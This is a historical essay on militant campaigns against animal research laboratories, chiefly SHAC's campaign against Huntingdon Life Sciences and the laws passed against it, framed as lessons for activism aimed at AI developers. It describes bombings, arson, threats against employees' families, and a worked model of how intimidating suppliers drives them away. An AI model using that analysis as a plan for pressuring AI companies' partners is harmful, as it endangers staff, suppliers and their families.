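# What campaigns against animal research laboratories suggest for activism aimed at AI developers

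## What were the campaigns against animal research laboratories?

Animal research means experiments on live animals for medicine, basic science or safety testing. Opponents often call it vivisection, and in Britain they have organised against it since the 1870s, mostly by lawful means. From the 1970s a small minority of opponents, first in Britain and then in the United States, turned to raids, sabotage and threats. The best-known campaign, Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), ran from 1999 to 2014 and aimed to close a single testing company, Huntingdon Life Sciences.

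Researchers who study terrorism now cite attacks on animal scientists, along with the Luddites' machine-breaking of 1811, as precedents for violence against the people behind a technology. They have in mind a case from April 2026, in which a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in private laboratories. The work is lawful, but some of its opponents think it is gravely wrong or a danger to everyone alive. The comparison with animal research is only partial, because animals in laboratories suffer now, whereas much of what AI's critics fear lies in the future and would harm people, including the critics. No published study seems to compare the two conflicts directly, so any lesson drawn from one for the other is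 an inference.

### What animal research is and who does it

British law defines a "regulated procedure" as any scientific or educational use of a living vertebrate, or of a cephalopod such as an octopus, that may cause at least as much pain, distress or lasting harm as a competently inserted needle. The Home Office, in its *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026), counted 2.54 million of these procedures in 2025, the lowest figure under the 1986 Act that regulates them. Almost half consisted of breeding genetically altered animals. Of the 1.32 million experimental procedures, 54% were for basic research, 26% were for applied research on diseases, and 19% were tests that regulators require, such as toxicity tests on new medicines. Mice were used in 56% of the experiments, and cats, dogs, horses and primates together in about 1%.

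Animal research in Britain requires three licences, for the person, the project and the place. Britain had 134 licensed establishments at the end of 2024, according to the Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024*. They include universities, drug companies and contract research organisations, which run tests for other companies, as Huntingdon Life Sciences did. Ten universities and research institutes carried out about 1.35 million procedures in 2025, according to figures published by the University of Cambridge. That is more than half the national total. The parallel with AI developers therefore fits the commercial testing firms better than the field as a whole.

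### Welfare, abolition and direct action

People who take the welfare position accept animal research within limits and want better oversight of it. Their standard is the 3Rs: replacement (using methods without animals wherever they will do), reduction (using as few animals as the aim allows) and refinement (keeping pain and distress to a minimum). British licence-holders must now follow these principles. The oldest welfare body, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, was founded in 1824.

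Abolitionists object to animal research itself, so better conditions for the animals would not satisfy them. Most of them work lawfully, through publicity, lobbying, lawsuits and undercover investigation. In practice they often ask for the same things as welfare groups. Cruelty Free International aims to end all animal testing, but after the regulator published its 2024 record of violations, the group called for stronger protection in *Over 22,000 animals suffer in UK laboratory law breaches*. Welfare groups and lawful abolitionists who press for limits in this way are the "moderate critics" of the field.

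Other abolitionists chose direct action, meaning they acted against targets themselves instead of asking an authority to act. Direct action can be lawful, as a picket usually is. The research centre CREST reserves the term "animal liberation movement" for the part of the wider animal rights movement that is willing to break the law, whether by trespass, property damage or worse. "Militants" is narrower and covers people who use or openly support sabotage, threats or personal intimidation. A person who trespasses in a laboratory to photograph the cages, and breaks nothing, has acted illegally but is not a militant in that sense.

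### From the Victorian societies to the Animal Liberation Front

The first opponents were respectable people. Bates's *Anti-Vivisection and the Profession of Medicine in Britain* recounts that doctors complained that vivisection offended the compassionate ethos of their profession. Christian anti-cruelty groups then took up the cause. By the 1870s British universities were copying the experimental physiology of France and Germany, and both sides expected many more experiments. The government appointed a Royal Commission in 1875, and in 1876 Parliament passed the Cruelty to Animals Act, the first law anywhere to regulate experiments on animals. The Act required experimenters to have a licence, generally to keep the animal under anaesthetic throughout, and to kill it before it woke if it was likely to be in pain.

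Holmes and Friese (2020), in *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, argue that this settlement was possible only because the negotiators left out the abolitionists. Scientists and humanitarians could agree on experiments under anaesthesia because they treated freedom from pain as an animal's only interest and ignored any interest it might have in staying alive. Many scientists resented the inspection, and abolitionists were also unhappy with the settlement. In 1898 the National Anti-Vivisection Society began to back bills that would restrict experiments without ending them. Frances Power Cobbe, a writer who had led the Victorian campaign, would accept only abolition and founded the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection (BUAV), now called Cruelty Free International.

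Militancy came much later and grew out of a dispute among opponents of fox hunting. In 1972 Ronnie Lee, Cliff Goodman and four others formed the Band of Mercy as a breakaway from the Hunt Saboteurs Association, which disrupted hunts without violence. *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2019) attributes the split to impatience with slow change and a sense that non-violence left saboteurs vulnerable to hunt supporters. The Band first attacked hunt vehicles, then laboratories, and in 1973 set fire to a laboratory under construction. Its members then described themselves to the press as "a non-violent guerrilla organisation". A member of the Hunt Saboteurs offered £250 for information about them, explaining, "We approve of their ideals, but are opposed to their methods" (quoted in Monaghan and da Silva, *Militant Animal Rights Activity*, 2023).

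In March 1975 a court sentenced Lee and Goodman to three years in prison for causing more than £50,000 of damage, though the judge called them "men of integrity and sincerity". Goodman gave up activism. Lee had feared that the sentences would frighten others off, but on his release he found that more people wanted to join. In 1976 he founded the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) with about 30 of them.

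Any group of vegetarians or vegans could act as the ALF if they followed the movement's guidelines. These were to free animals, to cause financial loss to people who exploited them, and to take every precaution against harming any animal, "human or otherwise". Small local cells chose their own targets, from butchers and furriers to animal breeders and laboratories. The cells were secret, but the movement had a press office and a Supporters Group, which published a bulletin.

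This arrangement made it hard for the police to work from one cell to the next. It also let the ALF call itself non-violent by definition, since its primer states that "any action involving violence" was not an ALF action. People who wanted to use violence could act under another name. Busher and colleagues note a large overlap in personnel between the ALF and groups such as the Animal Rights Militia, and report that some observers regard the newer names as little more than convenient labels. The ALF's claim to non-violence is therefore weak evidence about what its supporters did.

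### Raids and bombs in the 1980s

In the early 1980s some activists moved away from sabotage. Regional Animal Liberation Leagues entered laboratories in daylight, did as little damage as they could, and left with documents and film. Their evidence from a Royal College of Surgeons site in Kent led to a successful summons over poor ventilation in the cages. Others across the country copied the tactic, but it faded after the police began making mass arrests.

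Others turned to bombs. In 1982 the Animal Rights Militia claimed letter bombs sent to the leaders of the four main political parties. Attackers using the same name carried out six small bombings at scientists' homes in 1985 and planted four car bombs in January 1986. In 1987 Lee was sentenced to ten years for conspiracy to commit arson and other offences. In 1989 and 1990 unknown bombers used high explosive three times, once at Bristol University and twice under the cars of people who worked with research animals. Shrapnel from the last bomb reportedly injured a baby in a passing pushchair. Activists, including some ALF supporters, condemned these attacks. No one in the British movement has killed an opponent, which Busher and colleagues attribute partly to luck.

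The number of such actions is uncertain. ALF activists claimed 15 to 20 every night, or more than 5,000 a year. A British television programme, *Brass Tacks*, reported in 1986 that the ALF and similar groups had together carried out about 2,000 a year since 1982. In the United States, where activists had adopted the ALF name, a fire at a University of California laboratory in Davis did $5.1 million of damage in 1987.

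### The turn to one company at a time

Letter bombs continued into the mid-1990s under another new name, the Justice Department. Laboratories were affected more by a change later in the decade, when activists of every kind began to target one business at a time, aiming to close it. Early targets were breeders that supplied laboratories: Consort Kennels, the Hill Grove cat farm, and a guinea pig farm in Staffordshire. Several shut. Most of the targets were small, and campaigns also focused on cats, dogs and primates, which make up very little of the official count. Both choices probably helped, since a family business is easier to wear down than a university and a cat wins more sympathy than a mouse, but the closures alone don't prove it.

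*The early history of animal rights extremism*, published by Understanding Animal Research, an advocacy body that defends animal research, describes how campaigners went on to put pressure on a target's suppliers and customers (secondary targeting) and on the firms that dealt with those partners (tertiary targeting), because outsiders had little reason to resist. SHAC used this method against a large contract research organisation. Lee wrote in 2005 that the ALF had by then become more of "a back up to existing campaigns".

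### Lawful groups, open groups and secret cells

These single-target campaigns brought together people who had always been in contact. The movement included lawful societies such as the BUAV, open groups that ran stalls and marches while tolerating or applauding crime, and clandestine cells that committed it. These groups overlapped. The BUAV criticised property damage but used film from the Leagues' raids in its legal work, and until 1984 it gave office space to the ALF and its Supporters Group. It reportedly expelled the Supporters Group that May because activists had begun to target individuals. A press officer of the League Against Cruel Sports, which officially opposed illegal action, lost the job after being caught on the Royal College of Surgeons raid.

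There was also plenty of hostility within the movement. The ALF used its bulletins to look for "fifth columnists", and critics inside the movement blamed a "cult of militancy" for wrecking the chance of a mass campaign. Outsiders had trouble telling legal campaigners from people who broke the law, and public statements did not always make the difference clearer. SPEAK, a group formed in 2004 to stop a new animal laboratory at Oxford, said it was a legal campaign with no links to people who broke the law, but a court later jailed one of its founders for ten years for conspiracy to commit arson.

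### The dispute over the word "terrorism"

American officials adopted the term "terrorism" early. The FBI put the ALF on its domestic terrorism list after the Davis fire. In 2005 John Lewis, an FBI deputy assistant director, told a Senate committee that the ALF, the Earth Liberation Front (a radical environmental group) and SHAC were domestic terrorists "in the truest sense" because they advocated using or threatening unlawful force to coerce society and government for ideological ends. British police used the term "domestic extremism" instead.

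Monaghan and da Silva measured British usage by counting labels in *The Guardian*. In 347 articles from 1972 to 1998, terms for activism appeared in 36%, terms for extremism in 18% and terms for terrorism in 15%. Reporters began using the harsher terms with the letter bombs of 1982. Before that, they had tended to write of animal lovers who went too far. In 62 articles about SHAC from 1999 to 2020, the same three groups of terms appeared in 87%, 48% and 29%, but three articles contained most of the uses of "terrorism", and in this sample the word came from SHAC's opponents, including company spokesmen. *The Guardian* is one left-leaning newspaper, and the American studies that Monaghan and da Silva compared it with looked mainly at environmental saboteurs, so the comparison at most suggests a difference between the countries.

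The disagreement is partly about how to define terrorism. If it requires an attempt to frighten people by force, the letter bombs qualify but the daylight raids do not. Arson in an empty building is harder to classify. Someone who considers only the property damage will call it sabotage, while someone who considers the staff who come to work the next morning may well call it terrorism. Using one word for the whole movement hides these differences. Activists used separate names for the two kinds of action, carrying out raids as the Leagues and sending letter bombs as the Animal Rights Militia or the Justice Department, although the groups had some members in common.

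The choice of word also had practical effects. In the United States, it helped bring in special laws and longer sentences for arson and vandalism. In Britain, counter-terrorism police later put the ALF and SPEAK on a list of extremist ideologies, along with Extinction Rebellion, a nonviolent environmental protest group.

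## How did the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences work?

SHAC tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences by driving away the firms that did business with it. Greg Avery, his wife Natasha, and Heather Nicholson founded SHAC. Greg Avery and Nicholson had already taken part in the campaigns that closed Consort Kennels in 1997, after ten months of protest, and the Hill Grove cat farm in 1999, after about two years.

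For *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (2020), Ellefsen and Busher interviewed twenty of SHAC's organisers in 2013 and 2014, most of whom had been to prison, and a few of the campaign's opponents. One former ALF prisoner told them that in his day activists "just used to go all over the place". He called picking a single target "clever tactics" because places actually closed.

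Huntingdon was far bigger than any breeder. It was then the world's largest contract animal-testing company, testing medicines, pesticides and other chemicals for large corporations. Avery told an interviewer that the company was "in the middle of nowhere", so the best way to hurt it was through its finances, according to The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon*. Upton's *In Testing Times* (2011), an account of eleven months among activists in Liverpool, reports that SHAC began in 1999 and gave itself three years to close the company.

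### Two undercover films

Huntingdon was in trouble before SHAC existed. In 1997 two undercover investigators, working separately, released film from its laboratories in Britain and the United States. The British film showed staff hitting beagles. Later accounts often merge the two investigations and wrongly credit that film to the American group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA).

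In October 1996 Zoe Broughton, an undercover film-maker, took a job as a technician at Huntingdon's Cambridgeshire site. She worked there for ten weeks, most of them with a hidden camera. Channel 4's *A dog's life* (1997), broadcast on 26 March, showed two technicians hitting and shaking dogs and a third falsifying doses. All three lost their jobs, and the two who had abused the dogs pleaded guilty to cruelty, according to Broughton's *its a dogs life*, written a year later.

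PETA's film showed monkeys at Huntingdon's laboratory in East Millstone, New Jersey, where Michelle Rokke, a PETA employee, had also found work as a technician. *PETA, Procter & Gamble, and the Rokke Horror Picture Show* (1997), a report in the animal-protection newspaper Animal People, describes technicians dangling the monkeys and throwing some of them into cages. When one technician cut into a monkey's chest, the animal moved, and he remarked that it "could be out a little more". PETA alleged that he was dissecting a live animal. PETA also made allegations about puppies at the New Jersey laboratory, which may be one source of the confusion. Within weeks, an American research lobby's newsletter added to the confusion by crediting the British film to the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection.

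The British film prompted an investigation by the regulator, the Home Office, whose chief inspector found that the site did not have the right staff and had not always cared for its animals adequately. According to Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, ministers proposed in July to revoke the certificate that allowed the company to experiment on animals. Immediate revocation would have meant killing the animals already in experiments, including up to 1,000 dogs and 35,000 rats, and closing the company, with the loss of 1,400 jobs. The Home Office therefore set the revocation for 30 November and listed sixteen conditions for a new certificate. The company met them and received the new certificate on 29 September, as a minister told Parliament that autumn (Hansard, 1997). Some later accounts say that Huntingdon lost its licence for six months, but these dates leave no gap in which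 it had to stop work.

The American film hurt Huntingdon by driving away a customer, Procter & Gamble, which had commissioned the work on the monkeys. Procter & Gamble suspended its contracts on the day PETA showed the video. Its own inquiry found three Huntingdon employees at fault, and the company later ended all dealings with Huntingdon. It did finish two drug studies already under way, because American regulators required them and starting again would have used more animals. Huntingdon sued PETA, won a gag order, and dropped the suit in December, according to Animal People's *Court Calendar* (1998).

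Huntingdon lost a lot of business because of these investigations. By Broughton's figures, its share price fell from 126p to 50p after the broadcast. Mark Matfield of the Research Defence Society, which lobbied for animal research, said that scientists and business people felt the company "had transgressed in a very serious way". Customers who left for that reason were reacting to the film, so SHAC did not cause all of Huntingdon's problems over the next few years.

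### Why a partner firm leaves

SHAC relied on secondary and tertiary targeting, pressuring the firms around Huntingdon more than the laboratory itself. A tertiary target might have no dealings with the laboratory at all. In 2005 arsonists attacked the car of an executive at Canaccord, a Canadian brokerage, because its client Phytopharm, a British drug company, used Huntingdon. Canaccord then dropped Phytopharm. Robin Webb, a spokesman for the ALF, said that SHAC had taken "secondary picketing" from the trade unions.

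The campaign's theory, according to Pharmafile's *Animal rights and wrongs*, was that a laboratory cannot operate without firms to clean it, insure its staff, lend it money and handle its banking. These firms had other customers, so when campaigners turned up, their managers had to decide whether Huntingdon's business was worth the trouble.

That decision can be written as a simple sum. Let P be what the firm would lose in a year by leaving, S its extra spending on security, D the damage an attack would do, and p the chance of an attack in that year. The firm does better to leave if

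S + (p × D) > P

The figures below are invented to show how the sum works for three kinds of firm.

| Invented figures for one year | Cleaning firm | Large bank | Drug company with a study half done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from leaving (P) | £8,000 profit | £200,000 profit on a loan | £11 million (repeating the study, and a delayed medicine) |
| Extra security (S) | £6,000 | £500,000 | £600,000 |
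| Expected damage (p × D) | 20% × £20,000 = £4,000 | 20% × £1 million = £200,000 | 20% × £3 million = £600,000 |
| Expected cost of staying | £10,000 | £700,000 | £1.2 million |
| Cheaper choice | Leave | Leave | Stay |

The cleaning firm drops Huntingdon to save £2,000. It would have stayed if its managers had put the chance of an attack below 10%, so their beliefs matter as much as the real risk. An arson attack on one supplier could therefore frighten off many others that had not been attacked. The drug company stays even if it is certain of an attack, because £3.6 million is still much less than £11 million. The bank is far richer than the cleaning firm but leaves too, since the loan earns it little and it has many branches and employees to protect. The decision depends on the size of a firm's stake in Huntingdon, which can be very small even for a very large firm.

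In October 2005 John Lewis of the FBI testified at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Eco-Terrorism Specifically Examining Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty ("SHAC")* (2008). Lewis thought that companies doing business with Huntingdon made "a bottom-line decision" between exposing their staff, families and customers to harassment and withdrawing at small expense, leaving Huntingdon to find someone else. He was inferring this from outside the firms, but a Huntingdon spokesman gave much the same explanation in *That sinking feeling*, an article in the investor-relations trade publication IR Impact. The spokesman said of the City firms that had left, "I don't blame them in some respects."

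The sum leaves out the pressure on individual directors, which probably made firms quicker to cut ties with Huntingdon. The profit from a contract goes to the firm, so a director who has protesters outside the family home and is frightened for the children may give up a contract that the shareholders would rather keep.

It also leaves out Huntingdon's ability to respond. In the invented case, Huntingdon could keep its cleaner by paying £2,000 a year more, or hire another at a higher price. Pressure on partners then raises the target's costs, but it can close the company only if the total becomes unaffordable or if nobody will supply something essential at any price.

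### The near-bankruptcy of 2001

Ellefsen and Busher divide the campaign into three phases, and in the first, from 1999 to 2001, SHAC nearly succeeded. It started with the shareholders, writing to Huntingdon's 1,700 private investors in Britain in March 2000 and threatening to picket them. Hundreds immediately sold their shares. One pensioner who kept his shares found protesters outside his house holding pictures of beagle puppies.

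Financial institutions in the City of London then withdrew too. IR Impact reports that the fund manager Phillips & Drew sold a large stake after receiving bomb threats. HSBC and Barclays stopped holding shares on behalf of Huntingdon's investors after receiving threatening letters. Winterflood, a small firm that traded the shares, held out longer but withdrew when callers threatened its directors and traders with violence in their homes. The share price fell from 27.5p in early 2000 to about 3.5p by the end of 2001.

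One organiser recalled that about ten activists went to a London company's champagne reception for investors, where one of them kicked over a table. The next day the *Financial Times* quoted witnesses who described a terrifying attack, and the company dropped Huntingdon. This is an activist's memory, more than a decade old, but it fits the cleaning firm's calculation. Press reports led other managers to expect more danger than the event justified.

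The greatest danger to the company came from a loan of about £22 million from the Royal Bank of Scotland. According to IR Impact, the loan had expired in August 2000 and the bank would not renew it. *Huntingdon fighting to survive* (The Pharma Letter, 2001) reported that the company insisted the following January that the facility remained in place until the 19th, so the bank had presumably extended it during talks. Protesters picketed the bank's branches. Prime minister Tony Blair warned that drug companies would move their research abroad if the laboratory closed, and the home secretary gave Cambridgeshire police at least £1 million extra to deal with the protests, according to Times Higher Education.

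On the evening of 19 January an American investor, initially anonymous but later identified as the investment bank Stephens, took over from the bank. The new terms gave Huntingdon until June 2006 to repay, according to BBC News' *Drug testing lab saved* (2001). The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that reports on genetics and fertility research, said that the Royal Bank of Scotland wrote off £11 million after the government intervened, and that the financial regulator unusually let the new backers stay anonymous. Avery told the BBC that the company had merely survived bankruptcy. *huntingdons 11th hour reprieve* (2001), by the lawful campaign group Animal Aid, called the rescue little more than a stay of execution. Investors were more hopeful. The share price nearly tripled the next Monday morning, according to BBC News' *Lab firm faces fresh struggle* (2001), and the activists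 moved on to Huntingdon's customers.

By July no commercial bank would hold Huntingdon's account, and the company was again reportedly hours from bankruptcy. The government then arranged an account for it at the Bank of England, the central bank, which does not normally serve private companies. Huntingdon may not have been that close to closing, since campaigners could use the claim to show their strength and the company could use it to win help.

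Stephens soon withdrew, announcing in January 2002 that it would cut all ties with Huntingdon, as BBC News' *US bank turns back on Huntingdon* (2002) reported. By then Huntingdon was leaving the London Stock Exchange and reorganising under a new American parent, Life Sciences Research. American rules made it harder for activists to find shareholders' home addresses.

### Assaults and intimidation

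In February 2001, a month after the rescue, masked men attacked Brian Cass, Huntingdon's managing director, outside his home and hit him over the head with a pickaxe handle. A court later sent an animal rights activist to prison for three years for the assault. Another attacker sprayed a chemical into the eyes of Andrew Gay, the marketing director, on his doorstep, temporarily blinding him. SHAC's spokeswoman, Natasha Avery, condemned both attacks. Ronnie Lee, the founder of the ALF, did not, and seems to have approved of the attack on Cass.

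Beatings were rare, and nobody died, but intimidation was routine. Activists set fire to cars in people's driveways, threw bricks through their windows and threatened to harm their children. They sent hoax bombs, and sanitary towels that they said carried the AIDS virus. Neighbours of people linked to Huntingdon received hundreds of letters, some falsely calling those people paedophiles. In July 2001 activists drilled twenty holes in the sailing boat of a Bank of New York executive on Long Island and pushed it out to sea. The bank continued to handle Huntingdon's American-traded shares.

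For 2001, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body, counted 135 visits by activists to private homes, 60 cases of property damage and seven attacks that caused slight injury. It relied on reports from companies, and Upton found that it began compiling cases only in late 2002, so it must have compiled the 2001 figures afterwards. Its totals may be too high, because it was lobbying for tougher laws, or too low, because some victims kept quiet.

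Whether SHAC did these things depends partly on how SHAC is defined. Its open organisation researched Huntingdon's partners, chose targets and sent out the information. Cells that mostly called themselves the ALF carried out the sabotage. Avery denied that SHAC was involved in violence and blamed the ALF for the worst of it, but evidence in the later trials showed that some people from the open organisation had taken part in both kinds of action. Until 2002 SHAC also published reports from the ALF. At a SHAC rally in New Jersey in December 2002, Webb told the crowd that it did not matter whether Huntingdon closed through economic pressure or because "the employees are too scared to work there". Even a polite letter from SHAC therefore gave a firm good reason to consider what might follow.

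### The peak, 2002 to 2007

After the rescues, SHAC turned to services Huntingdon could not do without. In July 2002 it began a campaign against Marsh, a broker that it believed arranged the laboratory's insurance. Protesters camped near the Kent home of a Marsh employee, hung his name and address from the trees and called him a murderer. The site was far enough from his house to avoid a new law against protests at people's homes. Peachey (2002), in *Activists find new targets in fight against animal tests*, quotes him as saying that he worked on redevelopment projects and was not a director, although SHAC claimed he was. A SHAC spokesman said the aim was to target Huntingdon's "essential services", which would "cost them a lot of money". By the end of the year Marsh had dropped Huntingdon, and the government stepped in again, this time as insurer.

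The campaign in the United States grew more dangerous. In August 2003 two bombs went off at Chiron, a Californian biotechnology company linked to Huntingdon. Lewis believed the second, which was timed to explode later, was meant for the emergency crews. A month later a bomb packed with nails exploded at Shaklee, another Californian company. The people who claimed responsibility warned that they considered all of Huntingdon's customers and their families legitimate targets.

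In September 2005 a small New York firm, Carr Securities, began trading shares of Huntingdon's parent company. The next day activists vandalised a yacht club that they associated with Carr executives, and within three days Carr had publicly stopped trading the shares. The same month the New York Stock Exchange postponed listing the shares at the last moment. Senator James Inhofe, who chaired the hearing at which Lewis spoke, said that the exchange had given in to threats from SHAC and that other industries would be next. The shares later traded on the exchange's electronic market.

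Some small firms gave in quickly. *Crime in the Name of Animal Rights* (2005), a chronology by NAIA, an American group that supports animal research, reports that in October 2005 activists using the name Animal Rights Militia sent letters to the homes of directors at seventeen British companies. Nine of the companies cut their links with Huntingdon, most of them small builders and one a chain of nurseries. The other eight had not done so by the time of the report.

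Estimates of how many partners left vary. The FBI said in 2005 that well over 100 companies had cut their ties, among them Citibank, Merck, Johnson & Johnson and the accountants Deloitte & Touche. Ellefsen and Busher put the total for the whole campaign at more than 250, and Upton cites a claim of more than 270. *The Independent* wrote that the leaders had targeted only "more than 40 companies", perhaps because it counted the main ones. These totals don't show how many firms refused to leave or quietly came back, and they count a builder and a global bank equally.

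Most of the protest was lawful. Between 2000 and 2002 there were about 850 legal demonstrations outside Huntingdon's two main British sites, each with between four and 1,000 people. In 2006 British police recorded about 1,200 incidents connected with animal research. Most were part of the SHAC campaign, and about a quarter of the 1,200 were crimes. SHAC said in 2009 that 10,000 people were on its mailing list, while Avery put the hard core at about ten.

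### The arrests and the decline

On 1 May 2007, about 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium and arrested about 30 people, including SHAC's three founders. Courts jailed the founders in 2009 for conspiracy to blackmail, a long-standing offence, though new statutes also helped the police.

The campaign ended gradually. A former organiser remembered about 800 demonstrations around the world in 2008, when "it seemed to be going really well". Serious attacks on SHAC's targets in mainland Europe increased in 2009, and some involved home-made bombs and incendiary devices. But police records show that both lawful and unlawful protest in Britain fell steadily from 2006 to 2010, and more activists received long sentences in 2010. Some activists wanted the whole campaign to go underground, but it never did. The remaining organisers closed SHAC in August 2014.

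The campaigners' final statement called it the "biggest and most effective grassroots animal rights campaign the world has ever seen", and blamed its end on an "onslaught of government repression". Huntingdon also credited the police, and said it had managed to "grow its research business" even in the worst years. That is hard to accept in full, since the company needed two rescues in 2001 and lost its main backer in 2002. It may still be partly true, because a company's laboratories can stay busy while its lenders and shareholders abandon it. In 2012 Huntingdon had a turnover of £73 million and a very small profit.

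Prosecutors told the court in 2009 that damage and security had cost £12.6 million. Spread over the eight years before the arrests, that is about £1.6 million a year, or some 2% of Huntingdon's 2012 turnover, and the other firms that SHAC targeted probably bore part of it. This mattered to a company that made so little profit, but losing a bank was much more dangerous.

Huntingdon's chief executive, Andrew Baker, bought the company and took it off the stock market in 2009. It then merged with Harlan Laboratories, an American firm that bred animals for research, and the combined company took the name Envigo in 2015. LabCorp, a large American laboratory company, bought Envigo's testing business in 2019. Inotiv, another American company, bought the rest in 2021, including a breeding site where the treatment of beagles later led to a federal case.

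### Why the campaign failed to close Huntingdon

The number of partners that left Huntingdon, more than 250, was the wrong measure of the campaign's success, because the company needed only one lender, one bank account and one insurer at any given moment, along with cleaners and builders it could replace for a price. SHAC came closest to its aim in 2001, when it had driven out every commercial candidate for two of those roles. First an American investor filled the gap, and then the British state did. Pickets could not make the state withdraw as commercial partners had. The Bank of England does not keep an account for the sake of the fee, and ministers believed that much more than one company was at stake, because the drug industry had told them that it might leave Britain.

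The customers also had more to lose than the suppliers. Regulators require safety tests before a new drug can go on sale, and a company that abandons a study halfway has to pay for it again. Procter & Gamble finished its two studies in 1997 even though the film had appalled its managers. Some large drug companies did leave, including Merck and Johnson & Johnson. The campaign was meant to last three years, but GlaxoSmithKline, Roche and Novartis were still on SHAC's list of targets in October 2005, six years after it began.

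Huntingdon also made itself harder to reach. Moving its stock listing to the United States made its shareholders more difficult to identify, and after Baker bought the company there were no public shareholders left to frighten. By then SHAC had also lost much of the advantage of surprise. Several breeders targeted by activists had in effect retired, but Huntingdon's managers had no such easy way out, because SHAC would accept nothing short of closure. Judging by that stated aim, stricter welfare rules or fewer tests on dogs would not have ended the campaign, so the company had nothing to gain by offering them. No one seems to have tested this by negotiating.

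SHAC's success also led to a police crackdown. By threatening banks and stock exchanges, SHAC turned a dispute about animals into one about whether a lawful business could operate. Ministers had been slow to act for Huntingdon in 2000, but now they had to. Ellefsen and Busher think that repression explains much of SHAC's collapse but not all of it. Many of the organisers they interviewed had also come to believe that the campaign had neglected the public. "You now need the public opinion behind you if you want to achieve something," one said. SHAC's method did not depend on public support, because a frightened supplier would leave whatever the public thought. But when the arrests came, few people outside the movement would defend the campaign, and much of the wider animal rights movement was already criticising it.

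## How did governments and courts respond?

Britain already had laws against assault, arson and threats when SHAC began, but they were hard to use against the campaign. One activist might publish the address of a supplier's director, another might picket the house, and a stranger to both might set fire to the director's car. Only the arsonist had clearly committed a serious crime, and the police often could not find them. Over the next decade the British and American governments tried to make more of these acts punishable, and judges had to decide which were lawful protest.

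### Injunctions and policing in Britain

Some companies went to the civil courts. Under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, a victim of harassment can ask a judge for an injunction, and anyone who breaks it commits a crime and can go to prison for up to five years. Huntingdon won an injunction against SHAC in 2003 that kept protesters away from its employees' homes and limited demonstrations at its sites. The company only had to meet the civil standard of proof, which is lower than the criminal one.

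Roche, a drug company that used Huntingdon, sued in 2001 after an animal rights website named several of its employees. Staff had received death threats and one had been assaulted, according to the National Animal Interest Alliance's *Huntingdon and backer Stephens sue activists* (2012). Roche asked the court to stop activists from publishing names and addresses, and claimed damages for breach of copyright because activists had put plans of its buildings online.

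Injunctions worked best against people who organised openly, because a court could identify them and they had something to lose. Secret cells that were already committing arson could ignore a court order too.

Parliament also gave the police new powers. The Home Office's explanatory notes to the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* list the earlier changes. From 2001 officers could order protesters away from a private home. In 2003 Parliament cut the minimum size of a "public assembly", on which the police can impose conditions, from twenty people to two. It also extended the offence of aggravated trespass to buildings.

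These powers did not stop the campaign. CMS Law-Now's *New protection for businesses from animal rights extremists* (2005) gives the drug industry's figures for 2004, including 179 visits to the homes of directors and employees and 177 cases of property damage. There were almost three times as many damage cases as in 2002, though some of the rise may come from better reporting, because the industry began keeping these records only in late 2002. Arrests at demonstrations rose from 46 in 2003 to 124 in 2004, yet 42 companies cut their links with animal research in the last three months of 2004.

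In 2004 the police set up the National Extremism Tactical Co-ordination Unit in Cambridgeshire, where Huntingdon had its main site. The unit advised local forces and companies and helped connect cases around the country. Each local force saw only the incidents in its own area, which had helped small cells that travelled.

### The offences of 2005

In July 2004 the government announced that it might make it a crime to cause economic damage to the suppliers of animal researchers. This led to a group of clauses in the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 (SOCPA), which came into force on 1 July 2005 under the heading *Protection of activities of certain organisations*.

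Under section 145, it is an offence to do or threaten a "relevant act" with the intention of harming an animal research organisation, if the act or threat is intended or likely to make a firm break, end or refuse a contract with another party. That party need not be the laboratory, so the section also covers tertiary targeting. An arson attack like the one on the Canaccord executive's car, meant to make a broker drop a drug company that used Huntingdon, would count.

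A "relevant act" is either a crime or a tort that causes B loss. A tort is a civil wrong, such as trespass, for which the victim can normally only sue. Parliament excluded acts that are wrongful only because they persuade someone to break a contract. A campaigner can therefore write to a cleaning firm urging it to drop Huntingdon, or organise a boycott of the firm, without committing this offence. Parliament also exempted trade disputes, which protected the unions whose "secondary picketing" SHAC said it had copied.

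Section 146 makes it an offence to threaten a person with a crime or a harmful tort to make them act against their wishes, if the main reason for the threat is their connection with animal research. The Act lists twelve kinds of connection. They include a laboratory's employees, students, landlords, investors and suppliers, the suppliers' own employees, and the friends and relatives of all these people. The list also covers a nursery that looks after a laboratory worker's child.

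Either offence carries a maximum sentence of five years, and prosecutions require the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service. Other sections of the Act extended harassment law and made it an offence to harass people in their homes.

Critics thought section 145 far too severe. Newton, a lawyer, objected in *Off balance*, a Solicitors Journal article, that it turned minor offences, and even acts that were not otherwise crimes, into grave ones if a protester aimed them at animal research. If activists sit in a company's lobby for an hour and cost it some business, that would usually be a matter for a civil claim, but if the company supplies an animal research laboratory, they could go to prison. This is unlikely for a small protest, because prosecutors must prove intention and get the director's consent, but a campaigner cannot be sure of it in advance.

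The law might have been even broader without lobbying by campaign groups. Animal Aid, the BUAV and the civil liberties group Liberty sent briefings to the House of Lords while the bill was before Parliament. Animal Aid (2005) reported that peers then "significantly amended" the bill to reduce the risk to peaceful protest. Lawful opponents of animal research could still influence a law that the government had written against militants.

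Section 149 allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to extend these protections to other kinds of organisation. They may do so only after a series of acts against organisations of that kind, or people connected with them, that would have been offences if the victims had been animal researchers. Ministers therefore could not extend the protections to AI developers until several such acts had taken place.

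### The blackmail trial

In the main case against SHAC's leaders, prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to blackmail rather than relying on these offences. In English law, blackmail means making an unjustified demand with menaces, either for gain or to cause someone else a loss. SHAC demanded that companies cut ties with Huntingdon, and prosecutors said the menace was what would happen to those that did not.

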